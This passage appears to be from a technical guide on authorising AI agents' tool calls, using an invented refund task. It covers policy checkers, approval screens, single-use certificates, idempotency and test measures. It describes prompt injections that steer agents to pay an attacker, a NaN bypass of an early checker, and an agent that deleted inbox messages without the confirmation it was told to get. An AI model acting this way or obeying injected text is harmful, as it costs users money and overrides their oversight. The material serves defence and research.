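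Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher working alone, read public code at fixed versions, and later releases may differ. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may have further checks. The audit doesn't claim a security flaw in any of the three products, because their design leaves authorisation to the developer who builds the agent. The danger is that the developer doesn't know authorisation is left to them. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes the same gap in the Model Context Protocol, which has no built-in point for evaluating a policy before a call runs. Microsoft has an interest in pointing out this gap because it is developing a toolkit to fill it, but the observation agrees with the other audits.

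### ScopeGate step by step

Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate receives a tool name, its arguments and some trusted context. No language model takes part in the decision. The program works through these steps in order:

1. *Scope.* If the policy doesn't list the tool, refuse.
2. *Allowed values.* For each argument that has a list of allowed values, refuse if the call's value is not on it.
3. *Money ceiling.* If the tool moves money, refuse unless the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
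4. *Idempotency.* If the policy requires an idempotency key, refuse unless the trusted context contains one. The key lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
5. *Default deny.* Allow only a call that has passed every step, and treat any error in the program itself as a refusal.

For Dana's hypothetical task, the policy would list O-9931 as the only order and AC-20417763, the card charged for it, as the only destination, with a ceiling of 40 dollars. To keep model output out of this policy, the shop can have Dana enter the order number in a form and have code look up the card before the agent starts.

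Here are two calls that the agent might propose, with an invented account number for the thief:

| Step | 40 dollars to AC-20417763 | 40 dollars to AC-55830129 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | passes, the policy lists issue_refund | passes |
| Allowed values | passes, order and card are both on their lists | fails, the account is not on the list |
| Money ceiling | passes, 40 does not exceed 40 | not reached |
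| Idempotency | passes, the runtime supplied a key | not reached |
| Result | allow | deny |

The check refuses the call regardless of how the attached message is worded or why the model proposed it. It would do the same if a hidden flaw from the model's training had led to the call.

However, ScopeGate checks each call separately. If the agent proposed a second 40-dollar refund and the runtime attached a new key, the call would pass every step. The shop therefore also needs to count uses. *ToolFence* does this by reserving a use in the same indivisible operation as the check, so two simultaneous calls cannot both claim the last use.

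### How well ScopeGate held up

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 prepared attacks, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. Some disguised an account number with invisible characters or lookalike letters, some misspelled the tool's name, and others used strange amounts or left out the idempotency key.

In an adaptive test, another language model made 40 attempts and was told the reason for each refusal before it tried again. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls and allowed two harmless ones, and the other nine attempts were malformed. In a separate test, ScopeGate did not refuse any of 10 legitimate calls.

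The perfect scores against attacks are less impressive than they look, since a program that compares an account number with a list of one is bound to refuse every other number unless the code has a bug. The tests mostly search for such bugs, and they found one. An earlier prototype refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. An attacker could pass NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any comparison of size with NaN is false, so the prototype found that NaN was not greater than the ceiling and let the call through. The corrected version demands proof that the amount is in range:

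```
if amount > 40: deny                  # NaN gets through
if not (0 <= amount <= 40): deny      # NaN is refused
```

The test on legitimate calls is weak evidence because it is small. If ScopeGate wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls, it would still allow ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

How often an agent needs such a check depends partly on its model. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a companion test of 27 models, in which hostile text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 low-cost models attempted the action in 60.3 per cent of trials, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9 per cent. The test ran in a sandbox and nothing the models proposed could take effect outside it, so these were attempts rather than breaches.

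Individual models also varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, attempted the action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. Both groups contained models with high rates, and the source gives no margin of error for the two averages. Still, a support desk that handles thousands of tickets has a strong reason to choose a cheap model, and this evidence suggests that a cheap model will rely on the check more often.

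### Working out what a call touches

ScopeGate's lists work when an argument names the protected resource directly, but often it doesn't. For example, a calendar tool might take a start time and a duration, while the user's permission covers "June". The checker then needs a way to work out which resources the call will affect.

In AC4A, the permission system by Sharma and Grossman, each application supplies a permission function that takes the operation's name and actual argument values and returns the permissions the call needs. A request for events from 1 to 31 January 2024, for example, needs permission to read January 2024. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission for a year covers its months and days.

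AC4A then subtracts what the agent has from what the call needs. If the agent holds permissions *h₁* to *hₖ* for the action in question, the calculation is

*R₀ = { need }*

*Rᵢ = ⋃ { diff(n, hᵢ) : n ∈ Rᵢ₋₁ }*

Here diff(*n*, *h*) is the part of *n* that *h* doesn't cover, and the application supplies this function too. AC4A allows the call only if nothing remains after the last permission, that is, if *Rₖ* = ∅. If an agent tries to read June and July but has permission only for June, July remains and AC4A refuses the call. AC4A repeats the calculation for every action the call requires, since permission to read must not count as permission to write. The user's dashboard shows the remainder, so the user can see what permission to add.

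Permissions defined on resources rather than tools also apply to tools added later. If Dana's shop added a second tool that could change addresses, the existing permission on the customer's record would govern both tools. A rule written only for update_customer would not cover the new one.

The whole decision depends on the permission function, which AC4A cannot verify. If the function reports that a call reads only January when it really reads until mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. Such mistakes are easy to make. Sharma and Grossman's sample calendar function looks for words such as "create" and "update" in an operation's name and treats every other operation as reading, so an operation called delete_event would need only permission to read. A safer function would refuse any operation it didn't recognise.

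AC4A also works on web pages, where it hides parts of the page from agents that operate a browser. The default there is the opposite, so any element that the configuration doesn't mention stays visible. This is convenient because most of a page is headings and menus, but if a page added a button for issuing refunds, the agent could use it until somebody updated the configuration.

Sharma and Grossman evaluate AC4A with two case studies. One protects the history of a tic-tac-toe game. In the other, an agent books a flight using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. When the agent had permission to read the June calendar, it could not read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user granted permission for that flight, and even then it could not read the credit card. The researchers mostly triggered the forbidden requests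 by hand and did not run a benchmark of attacks, so the studies show that the mechanism works on real sites but do not measure its error rate.

Dana's task would also expose two gaps that the AC4A paper acknowledges. AC4A has no direct way to express a limit such as "up to 40 dollars", and its permissions last until someone removes them. An agent given permission to correct one delivery address could therefore change it again next week.

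### Checking relationships

Some permissions depend on how two things are connected. Dana's refund should go to the card that paid for O-9931, whichever card that is. Relationship-based access control stores such connections as facts and searches them when a request arrives. OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system of this kind, has a guide to using it for agents. For Dana, the shop might store these facts, in simplified form:

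```
task:T-4812            can_refund    order:O-9931
agent:support-agent    assigned_to   task:T-4812
card:AC-20417763       paid_for      order:O-9931
```

In OpenFGA's guide, every task starts with no permissions, and the guide recommends checking the user and the task separately. Before a refund, the shop would confirm that both Dana and this task may refund O-9931. It would also confirm that the agent making the call is the one assigned to the task, so another agent that learned the task's number couldn't use the task's permissions. The shop could then add its own check that the destination card paid for the order. That would block a refund to the thief's account without the shop having to write a list of accounts for each task.

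Amounts, times and counts need extra conditions because they are not relationships. OpenFGA can make a permission expire or limit how often it is used, but the application has to supply the current time and the number of earlier calls with each request. If the application miscounts, the limit fails. The application also has to delete a task's facts when the work ends. If it crashes before doing so, the permissions remain after the task ends, which is a good reason to give them an expiry time as well.

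The guide also allows broader grants. When a user chooses "always allow this", the system stores a permission that covers every task the agent will ever handle. That may be reasonable for reading tickets, but a clerk who chose it for refunds would lose most of the benefit of writing a task record.

### Where to put the check

Mellafe Zuvic suggests three places for the same decision code: inside the application, in a proxy on the same machine, or in a central gateway. The tests covered only the first. In principle, any of the three works if every consequential call passes through the check, but this is much easier to guarantee in some places than in others. The places also differ in how much information about the task is available to the check.

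A check inside the application can read the whole task record, but other code in the application may skip it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) therefore describes this coverage as typically best-effort. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists the routes that a complete system must cover, including retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a service's own software library, shell commands and background jobs.

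A local proxy, or sidecar, is a separate program that intercepts the agent's outgoing traffic. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that because the proxy is outside the agent's code, a company can use the same one with different models and frameworks. The proxy needs network rules that block every other route from the agent to its tools. In *Mandato* (2026), the tool servers block these routes by accepting only connections authenticated with the proxy's cryptographic identity. An agent that discovered the payment service's address still could not connect to it directly.

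A gateway does the same job for all of a company's agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as simpler to run and audit, but warns that it is a single point of failure and cannot control what an agent reads from memory or does inside a code sandbox. In AWS's gateway, rules can refer to the user's role, the tool's arguments and the time of day. A rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it.

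The target service has final control over a call, since no refund can happen without it. But as Surapani and colleagues observe, the service often has information only about who holds the credential, not about the agent's task or the text that influenced the agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore includes some duplicate checks in its design for agents that manage servers. The gateway blocks bad calls early because it has more context, and the target system repeats some of the checks because nothing can bypass it.

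Applied to Dana's shop, the comparison looks like this:

| Place | What it can see | What can go around it |
|---|---|---|
| inside the application | the task record and every argument of the proposed call | a shell command or a direct call to the payment service |
| local proxy | outgoing requests, and the task record if the runtime supplies it | any network route that the proxy doesn't cover |
| central gateway | the user, the agent and the arguments, for all agents | direct routes and credentials that work without the gateway |
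| payment service | the payment, the original transaction and the credential | nothing, for payments made through that service |

An operating-system sandbox can close some of these routes by limiting which files and network addresses a program may reach. It can block all traffic to the payment service, but it can't easily distinguish a good refund from a bad one. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a guard checks each proposed call, and the sandbox reacts when a running tool tries to reach a resource. The sandbox would have blocked some legitimate web requests, so the surrounding program sends those itself once the guard approves them. As a result, the sandbox can't stop one of these requests if the guard approves it by mistake.

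For the invented shop, the most practical arrangement is for the runtime to check each call against the full record, so that the check can take Dana's task into account. The payment service then accepts connections only from the runtime and enforces the limits in the token, which still apply if the agent gets around the runtime's check.

A company that adds a check to a working system will want to know what the check would break. AWS recommends running new rules in log-only mode on live traffic and reviewing the decisions before switching to enforcement. *ZeroGate* warns that such a trial can reveal missing rules and needless refusals but cannot show that the system would stop anything, because every call still runs. Before relying on the check, the shop should try to reach the payment service by each of the other routes.

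### Legitimate calls that the rules did not foresee

Suppose the customer's card has expired and the customer asks for the refund to go to a new one. ScopeGate would refuse both the new card and the thief's account because neither is on the list. The ten legitimate calls in its test could not reveal this problem, because any call that passed had to use values the policy already allowed.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a rule that accepts a recipient if it appears in the user's request or in another source that the policy's author has marked as trusted. The paper compares this system with Progent, whose model-written rules often allow only the values that the model expected from the request. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, agents completed 78.35 per cent of ordinary tasks under AgentCap and 68.04 per cent under Progent. When attacks were present, the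 figures were 74.88 and 59.64 per cent.

The comparison is tilted somewhat in AgentCap's favour. Its researchers wrote a policy by hand for each AgentDojo domain, using the descriptions of the test tasks, while Progent had to generate its rules as it went along. Each result also comes from a single run. AgentCap lowered the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. The checks added little delay, since each took less than a fifth of a millisecond.

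On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 5.09 per cent of attacks also got through. Some of these only asked the model to write something, which no check on tool calls can prevent. The others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or a field whose source nobody had labelled.

In AgentCap, a refusal also affects later calls. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and loses 30 per cent with every refusal or other anomaly. After three anomalies, the system revokes all the agent's permissions. This stops an attacker from probing the rules indefinitely, but it can also block legitimate calls. In the sample banking policy, sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, and a normal call raises the score by only 1 per cent of its distance from 1. At those rates, one refused call would block payments until the agent had made 79 normal ones. Anybody who could plant a bad instruction in a ticket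 could delay other customers' refunds, so a shop would do better to keep a separate score for each task.

*ToolFence* sends unforeseen calls to a separate model, which can approve a new permission for the task. Without this step, agents under attack completed 35.8 per cent of their users' tasks, compared with 44.3 per cent for the full system and 40.1 per cent with no defence. A check that can only refuse calls may therefore leave users with fewer finished tasks than no check. In the same test, asking a model about every call took twice as long as the full system and let slightly more attacks succeed.

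Once a model can add permissions, an attacker can try to persuade it to do so. *ToolFence* did worst on long attacks that spread their instructions over several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary step. With the model Qwen3-max, 29.4 per cent of these attacks succeeded, compared with 76.3 per cent with no defence. *ToolFence* still had the lowest rate of any defence in the comparison, but that rate is too high for a system that pays out money. In the earlier test of 285 unauthorised calls, the five that passed every condition all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. No check on sources could have caught these calls, because the account details came from the right source.

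When a card has expired, the shop could first check for a trusted record from the payment service that the bank issued the new card to replace the old one. If there is one, code can add that connection and the refund can go ahead. Otherwise, the shop can't tell an honest customer from a thief, because either would have supplied only an account number and a request. The call should then stay blocked until a person has found out who is asking.

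## Approving, executing and confirming changes to records

The customer whose card has expired can get a refund only if a person decides where the money should go. Asking a person is the usual solution when the rules don't determine what to do, but it protects the shop only if that person reads the question and the system then does exactly what they agreed to.

### Which changes need a person

AWS recommends human review for tools that change things, such as database writes, outgoing email and financial transactions. Both of Dana's requests fit that description. Read literally, the advice would make her approve a refund and an address change that she has just asked for. When every value in a call comes from her request or from a source the shop chose in advance, a second click adds little. Approval is more useful when a call goes beyond the request, as in these invented cases:

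| Proposed change | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|
| 40 dollars to the card that paid for O-9931 | nobody else, because Dana's request covers it |
| 45 dollars to the same card | Dana, because it exceeds her grant |
| 40 dollars to a new card | a second employee, after contacting the customer through details already on file |
| 60 dollars to any card | nobody can, because company policy limits refunds to 50 dollars |

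Even in the first row, Dana may have typed the wrong order number, which no automatic check would detect. The shop can show her the customer's name and the item as she fills in the form, so she may notice the mistake without another prompt later.

AWS places the review in the execution path, so the workflow pauses, sends a request to the reviewer and resumes only after an answer. Telling the model to ask first is a much weaker safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The runtime should never treat an unanswered request as approved. AWS also advises setting a time limit and passing unanswered requests to someone else, so that one absent reviewer does not hold up legitimate work.

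### How carefully people read approval prompts

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the same post, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

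Anthropic published these results to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. But independent evidence also suggests that users often don't review prompts carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

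*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code the file contains.

An automated reviewer may help with dangerous commands, but it will not necessarily detect actions the user didn't authorise. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 real agent sessions through an earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer, it stopped 6 of the 291 calls that went beyond the user's earlier consent. They point out that the reviewer was meant to find risky operations, and most of these calls looked ordinary. Such a reviewer might miss a 40-dollar refund to a thief for the same reason.

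### What the approval screen should show

An action can look harmless because the evidence against it lies several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the user cannot tell from the request that the file contains the prohibited rows.

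The researchers compared four approval screens. Eighty volunteers each used one screen for 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| the arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
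| the same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of rearranging that information is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either version.

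These volunteers were probably more alert than a clerk would be, since reviewing was their whole task and half the requests were unsafe. They still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions when using the best screen. An approval screen can therefore support the runtime's checks but can't replace them.

Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's original instruction, showing the exact tool, object and recipient, stating the combined effect, and linking each claim to its evidence. The values should come from a trusted recorder, never from the agent's description of its own work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and add that the screen should make clear whether a person can reverse the action. If the customer turned out to be owed 45 dollars, Dana's screen might read:

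```
You asked for:  refund 40.00 dollars on order O-9931
Proposed call:  refund 45.00 dollars on order O-9931
Goes to:        AC-20417763, the card that paid for this order
Effect:         the customer gets 5.00 dollars more than you requested
Evidence:       order O-9931, price and delivery charge
Reversible:     no, once the payment service has paid
Valid for:      10 minutes, one refund
```

As with clarifying questions, code should fill in this screen from the proposed call and the order record, so that text in the ticket cannot influence the wording.

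### Tying the approval to the exact values

Dana's approval would be worthless if the agent could change the account afterwards. Hossain and colleagues cite work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. Vivek Vuppala's article in Biometric Update describes a procedure that prevents this. In his hypothetical example, an employee called Emily asks a company assistant for view access to a customer's usage dashboard.

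1. The workflow takes Emily's identity from her login and finds her account in the analytics application.
2. The agent looks for the dashboard in a catalogue that contains only what Emily may discover. If two match, it asks her to choose.
3. A policy check confirms that she may request this access.
4. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit.
5. When she confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
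6. The request system compares the submission with that record and accepts it once.

A confirmation expires if the agent doesn't use it, and the agent needs a new one for a different dashboard or a higher level of access. Expiry matters because the facts behind an approval can change. If Dana approved a refund on Monday and a colleague settled the complaint on Tuesday, the agent should not be able to use her approval on Wednesday.

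Liao and colleagues use a digest, a short code calculated from a call's exact arguments, to limit each TraceGrant approval to one call. After the user logs in again and approves, the system issues a short-lived permission tied to the session, the tool and the digest. Changing the amount from 45 dollars to 46, or changing one character of the account number, produces a different digest, so the permission doesn't cover the changed call.

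None of this helps if the agent can press the approve button itself, which it could do if it controlled Dana's browser. Vuppala accepts an ordinary login session as proof for routine requests. For riskier ones, Vuppala recommends proof that the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that a live person is present. For a refund to a new card, the passkey should belong to the second employee. A passkey tap proves that a person was there, but not that they read the screen.

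### Asking fewer questions

Asking less often can reduce approval fatigue. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one clearly limited request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. But a reused approval may cover more than the person had in mind.

ConLeash, the system by Li and colleagues, attaches a boundary to each approval. It describes each call by what the call reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effect the call has. If a user lets an agent search one project folder, the agent can search that folder again without a prompt, but it needs new approval to search the user's whole home directory. In the trial with 16 users, 41.9 per cent of calls were allowed under an earlier approval. In the 50 real sessions, ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary, while an ordinary "Always Allow" for the whole tool would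 have caught none.

ConLeash uses a language model to translate each call into its terms, and the model can get a boundary wrong. ConLeash's rules also cannot yet express a time limit such as "allow for today", which a shop would need for refunds.

Reusable rules worked much less well when they covered broad categories. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach and did not spend reliably less time overall.

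This is partly due to the rules they chose. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which only postponed the decision. When prompted, these participants approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided on everything. Yan's data do not establish why. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the group with rules, which makes the comparison somewhat less secure. Still, the categories fit the decisions poorly. Dana couldn't sensibly choose "always" or "never" for spending money, because the right answer depends on the order, the amount and the account.

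Approving a plan is another way to group questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves the plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of plans, which may be because people examine plans more closely or because plans contain more to object to. For Dana, one screen could show the refund and the address change together, with every value filled in. If a later call differed from either line, the runtime would have to request approval again.

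Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. If Dana rejects a proposal for 45 dollars because the shop never refunds delivery charges, the agent should not then propose 44.

### Well-formed transactions and separation of duty

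In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson based a model of computer security on two rules that companies already used for changing important records. One is that users may change protected data only through well-formed transactions, which are procedures that take records from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every payment out of one account needs a matching entry in another, so an isolated false entry leaves the books out of balance.

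Separation of duty divides an operation among different people. For example, one employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises the payment. Fraud then requires at least two of them to cooperate.

For the shop, issue_refund should be a well-formed transaction that confirms the order still has money to refund, reserves the amount, requests the payment and records the result. A general tool for editing the database would let the agent mark an order as refunded without paying anyone, or clear the mark and pay again.

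In Vuppala's procedure, the agent may only submit Emily's request. A designated approver decides on it, and a provisioning service holds the credential for changing access. That service reads the approved account, dashboard and access level from the workflow's record, not from anything the agent writes. Before making the change, it checks again that Emily is eligible and that the approver has authority over the dashboard. A second agent would be a poor substitute for the approver because the text that misled the first agent could also mislead the second.

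### A certificate for one call

TraceGrant turns a decision to allow a call into an Effect Certificate, which the enforcement point must have before it can send the call. Liao and colleagues write it as

*κ = ⟨ id, o, τ, Canon(θ), Π, b ⟩*

For Dana's refund, the parts would be:

| Part | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *id* | the contract | the one for Dana's task |
| *o* | the step that is now due | the refund |
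| *τ* | the tool | issue_refund |
| Canon(*θ*) | the arguments in a standard form | O-9931, 40.00, AC-20417763 |
| *Π* | the proof for each authority-bearing argument | order and amount from Dana's request, account from the order record |
| *b* | the budget for this call | one refund left |

The standard form prevents false mismatches, such as between 40 and 40.00, which are the same amount. The enforcement point sends the call only if the tool, the arguments and the current step all match the certificate exactly.

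Changing any argument requires a new decision, because the earlier decision relied on proofs about specific values. For example, the proof that account AC-20417763 paid for the order does not justify a refund to any other account. Even a smaller refund needs a new check. If the agent refunded 30 dollars under a certificate for 40, it would stay within every limit but use up the task's only refund and leave the customer 10 dollars short.

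The enforcement point uses up the certificate when it sends the call, without waiting for the payment service to answer. If it waited, the agent could send a second refund while the first was still in progress. In the researchers' implementation, the certificate stays inside one protected program. If the decision and enforcement points ran on different machines, the certificate would need authentication, an expiry time and protection against replay.

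### When the refund times out

Suppose the runtime sends Dana's refund and hears nothing for 30 seconds. The runtime cannot tell whether the payment service has paid. The customer is owed 40 dollars and would receive these amounts:

| What happened to the first request | No retry | Retry as a new request | Retry with the same idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|
| it never arrived | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| the service paid, but the reply got lost | 40 | 80 | 40 |

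Only the last column gives the right result in both cases. The runtime creates the key once for the whole operation, stores it before the first attempt and sends it with every retry. The payment service keeps the key with the result. If the key arrives again, the service returns that result without paying again. In Vuppala's example, an identical retry of Emily's request returns the original tracking number without creating a second request.

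The service should also compare the arguments and refuse a known key that arrives with a different amount or account. It has to claim the key before it starts to pay. If it recorded the key only afterwards, it could receive two retries at once, find no record for either, and pay twice.

One-use certificates can work with retries if the runtime treats a retry as the same operation. TraceGrant sends every retry back to the decision point because the first attempt used up its certificate. If a refund's outcome is unknown, the shop's decision point could issue a new certificate only for the same arguments and key.

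The key may not prevent a duplicate payment if the agent changes its plan. If the runtime reports the timeout to the model, the model may propose two refunds of 20 dollars instead, on the assumption that 40 was too much for one payment. The runtime would treat these as new operations and give each a new key. If the first request had gone through, the payment service would not recognize the new refunds as duplicates, and the customer would receive 80 dollars in total. Zhou and Zhang point out that ordinary transaction systems assume a retry repeats the same request, whereas an agent may change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool.

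The runtime should therefore retry on its own and tell the model only that the refund is pending. It also needs a limit on total compensation for the whole task. If it counts the first 40 dollars as spent until it confirms that the refund failed, the limit blocks the two refunds of 20 dollars. The limit has to cover every tool that can compensate the customer. If the shop had another tool that issued store credit, a limit on issue_refund alone would let the agent compensate the customer twice.

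### When two agents share one limit

Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem that doesn't involve a timeout. A user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items.

Checking a shared counter is not enough if the check and the purchase are separate steps:

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Items bought |
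|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads "1 remaining" | | 0 |
| 2 | | reads "1 remaining" | 0 |
| 3 | buys, writes "0 remaining" | | 1 |
| 4 | | buys, writes "0 remaining" | 2 |

The remedy is an atomic reservation, the indivisible check and claim that ToolFence uses. In a database, a single command can do this:

```sql
UPDATE task_limits
SET    remaining = remaining - 1
WHERE  task_id = 'BUY-1' AND remaining >= 1;
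```

If both agents send the command at once, the database applies one first. That command changes a row, so its agent may go on to buy. The other command changes no row because nothing remains, so its agent has to stop. For a limit on money, the same command would subtract the dollar amount. If Dana's task allowed 40 dollars and two agents each tried to refund 25, the second reservation would fail because only 15 dollars remained.

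A reservation becomes permanent if the purchase succeeds. If the service confirms that the purchase failed, the runtime releases the reservation, and the item no longer counts toward the limit. If the outcome is unknown, the runtime should keep the reservation and query the service about the original request. Releasing the reservation too early would allow a second purchase while the first might still go through.

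### Cancelling a change in progress

Suppose Dana learns from a colleague that the customer has already received the money, and she cancels the task. What her cancellation achieves depends on how far the refund has got:

| State of the refund | Effect of cancelling |
|---|---|
| waiting for approval | the runtime closes the request and refuses any later answer |
| certificate issued, nothing sent | the runtime cancels the certificate and releases the 40 dollars |
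| sent, outcome unknown | the runtime blocks retries, but the first request may still succeed |
| paid | none; recovering the money is a new task |

The third row is difficult because, as Zhou and Zhang note, withdrawing the grant doesn't show whether the service completed the original request. If the shop deleted its record of the refund at that point, it would lose the information it needed to find out. They recommend keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorisation under which the runtime sent it.

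Cancellation works in the second row only if the runtime checks the grant immediately before it sends the call. A version number makes this check practical. If Dana approved version 1 of the grant and then cancelled it, the grant's current version would no longer match the version on the certificate, and the call would fail.

Undoing a change to a record is a second change with its own risks. Suppose the runtime saves a customer's old address so that it can write it back after an agent changes it. The customer may have entered a newer address in the meantime, so the runtime should restore the old one only if the record still contains the address the agent wrote. Correcting the record also will not bring back a parcel that has already left the warehouse.

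### Confirming that the change happened

An approved call may fail, and a successful reply may conceal a wrong result. TraceGrant therefore issues an Effect Receipt only if four conditions hold:

1. The tool and arguments that ran match the certificate.
2. The tool reports success.
3. The result meets the contract's conditions, such as a refund of 40 dollars on O-9931.
4. The proofs behind the arguments are still valid.

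Only a receipt can mark a change as complete. Before the agent reports success to the user, a Final-Answer Gate checks that every required step either has a receipt or other admitted evidence, or is excused under the contract. Dana's agent could not report the ticket as finished after the refund alone, because the address change would still be open.

Liao and colleagues tested these controls on 126 cases built from 21 AgentDojo tasks. In 21 cases everything went normally, and in 18 the agent faced a problem it could legitimately recover from. In 63, the researchers made a tool fail, changed the arguments it received or spoiled its result. The other 24 involved partly finished work or a premature claim of success. They ran every case in three configurations:

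| Configuration | Erroneous completion claims accepted |
|---|---|
| receipts and final check | 0% |
| final check without receipts | 58.2% |
| receipts without final check | 100% |

Without receipts, the system marked each step as complete when it sent the call, so the final check relied on false information. Without the final check, receipts still detected every execution fault, but the agent could claim success anyway.

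The perfect score shows that the two controls work together as designed. It is weaker evidence about how they handle faults in real services, because the researchers inserted the faults where the controls could observe them. The full system also completed only 79.3 per cent of normal cases, so a shop would still need people to finish some ordinary tasks.

A receipt confirms that the action matched its authorisation, but the authorisation can be wrong. In the earlier attack on TraceGrant, the agent paid the poisoned bill, and the receipt confirmed that the payment matched its certificate.

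The condition for success also has to describe what the user wanted. Vuppala points out that a missing licence can prevent Emily from opening the dashboard even after her request is approved and the application lists her permission. The agent should therefore check what Emily's account can do, because a test with its own service account wouldn't show whether she can open the dashboard. Similarly, in Dana's case, it would be a mistake to report that the customer has the money when the payment service has only accepted the request.

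Vuppala wants the agent to tell the user when it can't check the outcome, and to pass the problem and the request number to the responsible team. Dana would then know that the refund is unconfirmed, and her colleagues could check that request with the payment service before anyone sent another 40 dollars.

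## Testing whether the controls hold

If Dana's agent handles a hundred tickets without a wrong refund, the shop still doesn't know whether its checks work. They may have stopped every bad call, or the model may never have proposed one. A useful test has to tell these cases apart, because the shop may change its model and the next attacker may write a more persuasive message.

### What to measure

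Researchers usually report the first three measures in this table. A shop that wants to rely on its controls also needs the last two.

| Measure | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign task success | share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task | the customer gets 40 dollars and the address is right |
| Utility under attack | share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task | the same, with the hostile message attached to the ticket |
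| Attack success rate | share of attacked runs that reach the attacker's goal | the thief gets the money |
| Wrongly denied calls | share of legitimate calls that the runtime refuses | the runtime blocks a refund to the right card |
| Unauthorised effects still permitted | effects outside the grant that the controls would allow if the agent tried them | the runtime would pay the thief, though no run has yet proposed it |

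An agent that refuses every call has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of useful work. Utility under attack is one such measure, but it counts a run as useful even if the agent also did what the attacker wanted. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed the user's task in 50.0 per cent of attacked runs and the attacker's in 57.7 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so the agent must have done both in at least 7.7 per cent of runs. The shop should therefore also count the runs in which the agent did what Dana asked and nothing unauthorised.

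When an agent tries something outside its grant, Zhou and Zhang want tests to record whether the system blocked the attempt or carried it out. They also want tests to count permitted plans that the system wrongly rejects. And they point out that a normal run can leave excessive access unused, so a tester who watches only what the agent does will miss it. In the notation used earlier for lost restrictions, the tester is looking for the members of

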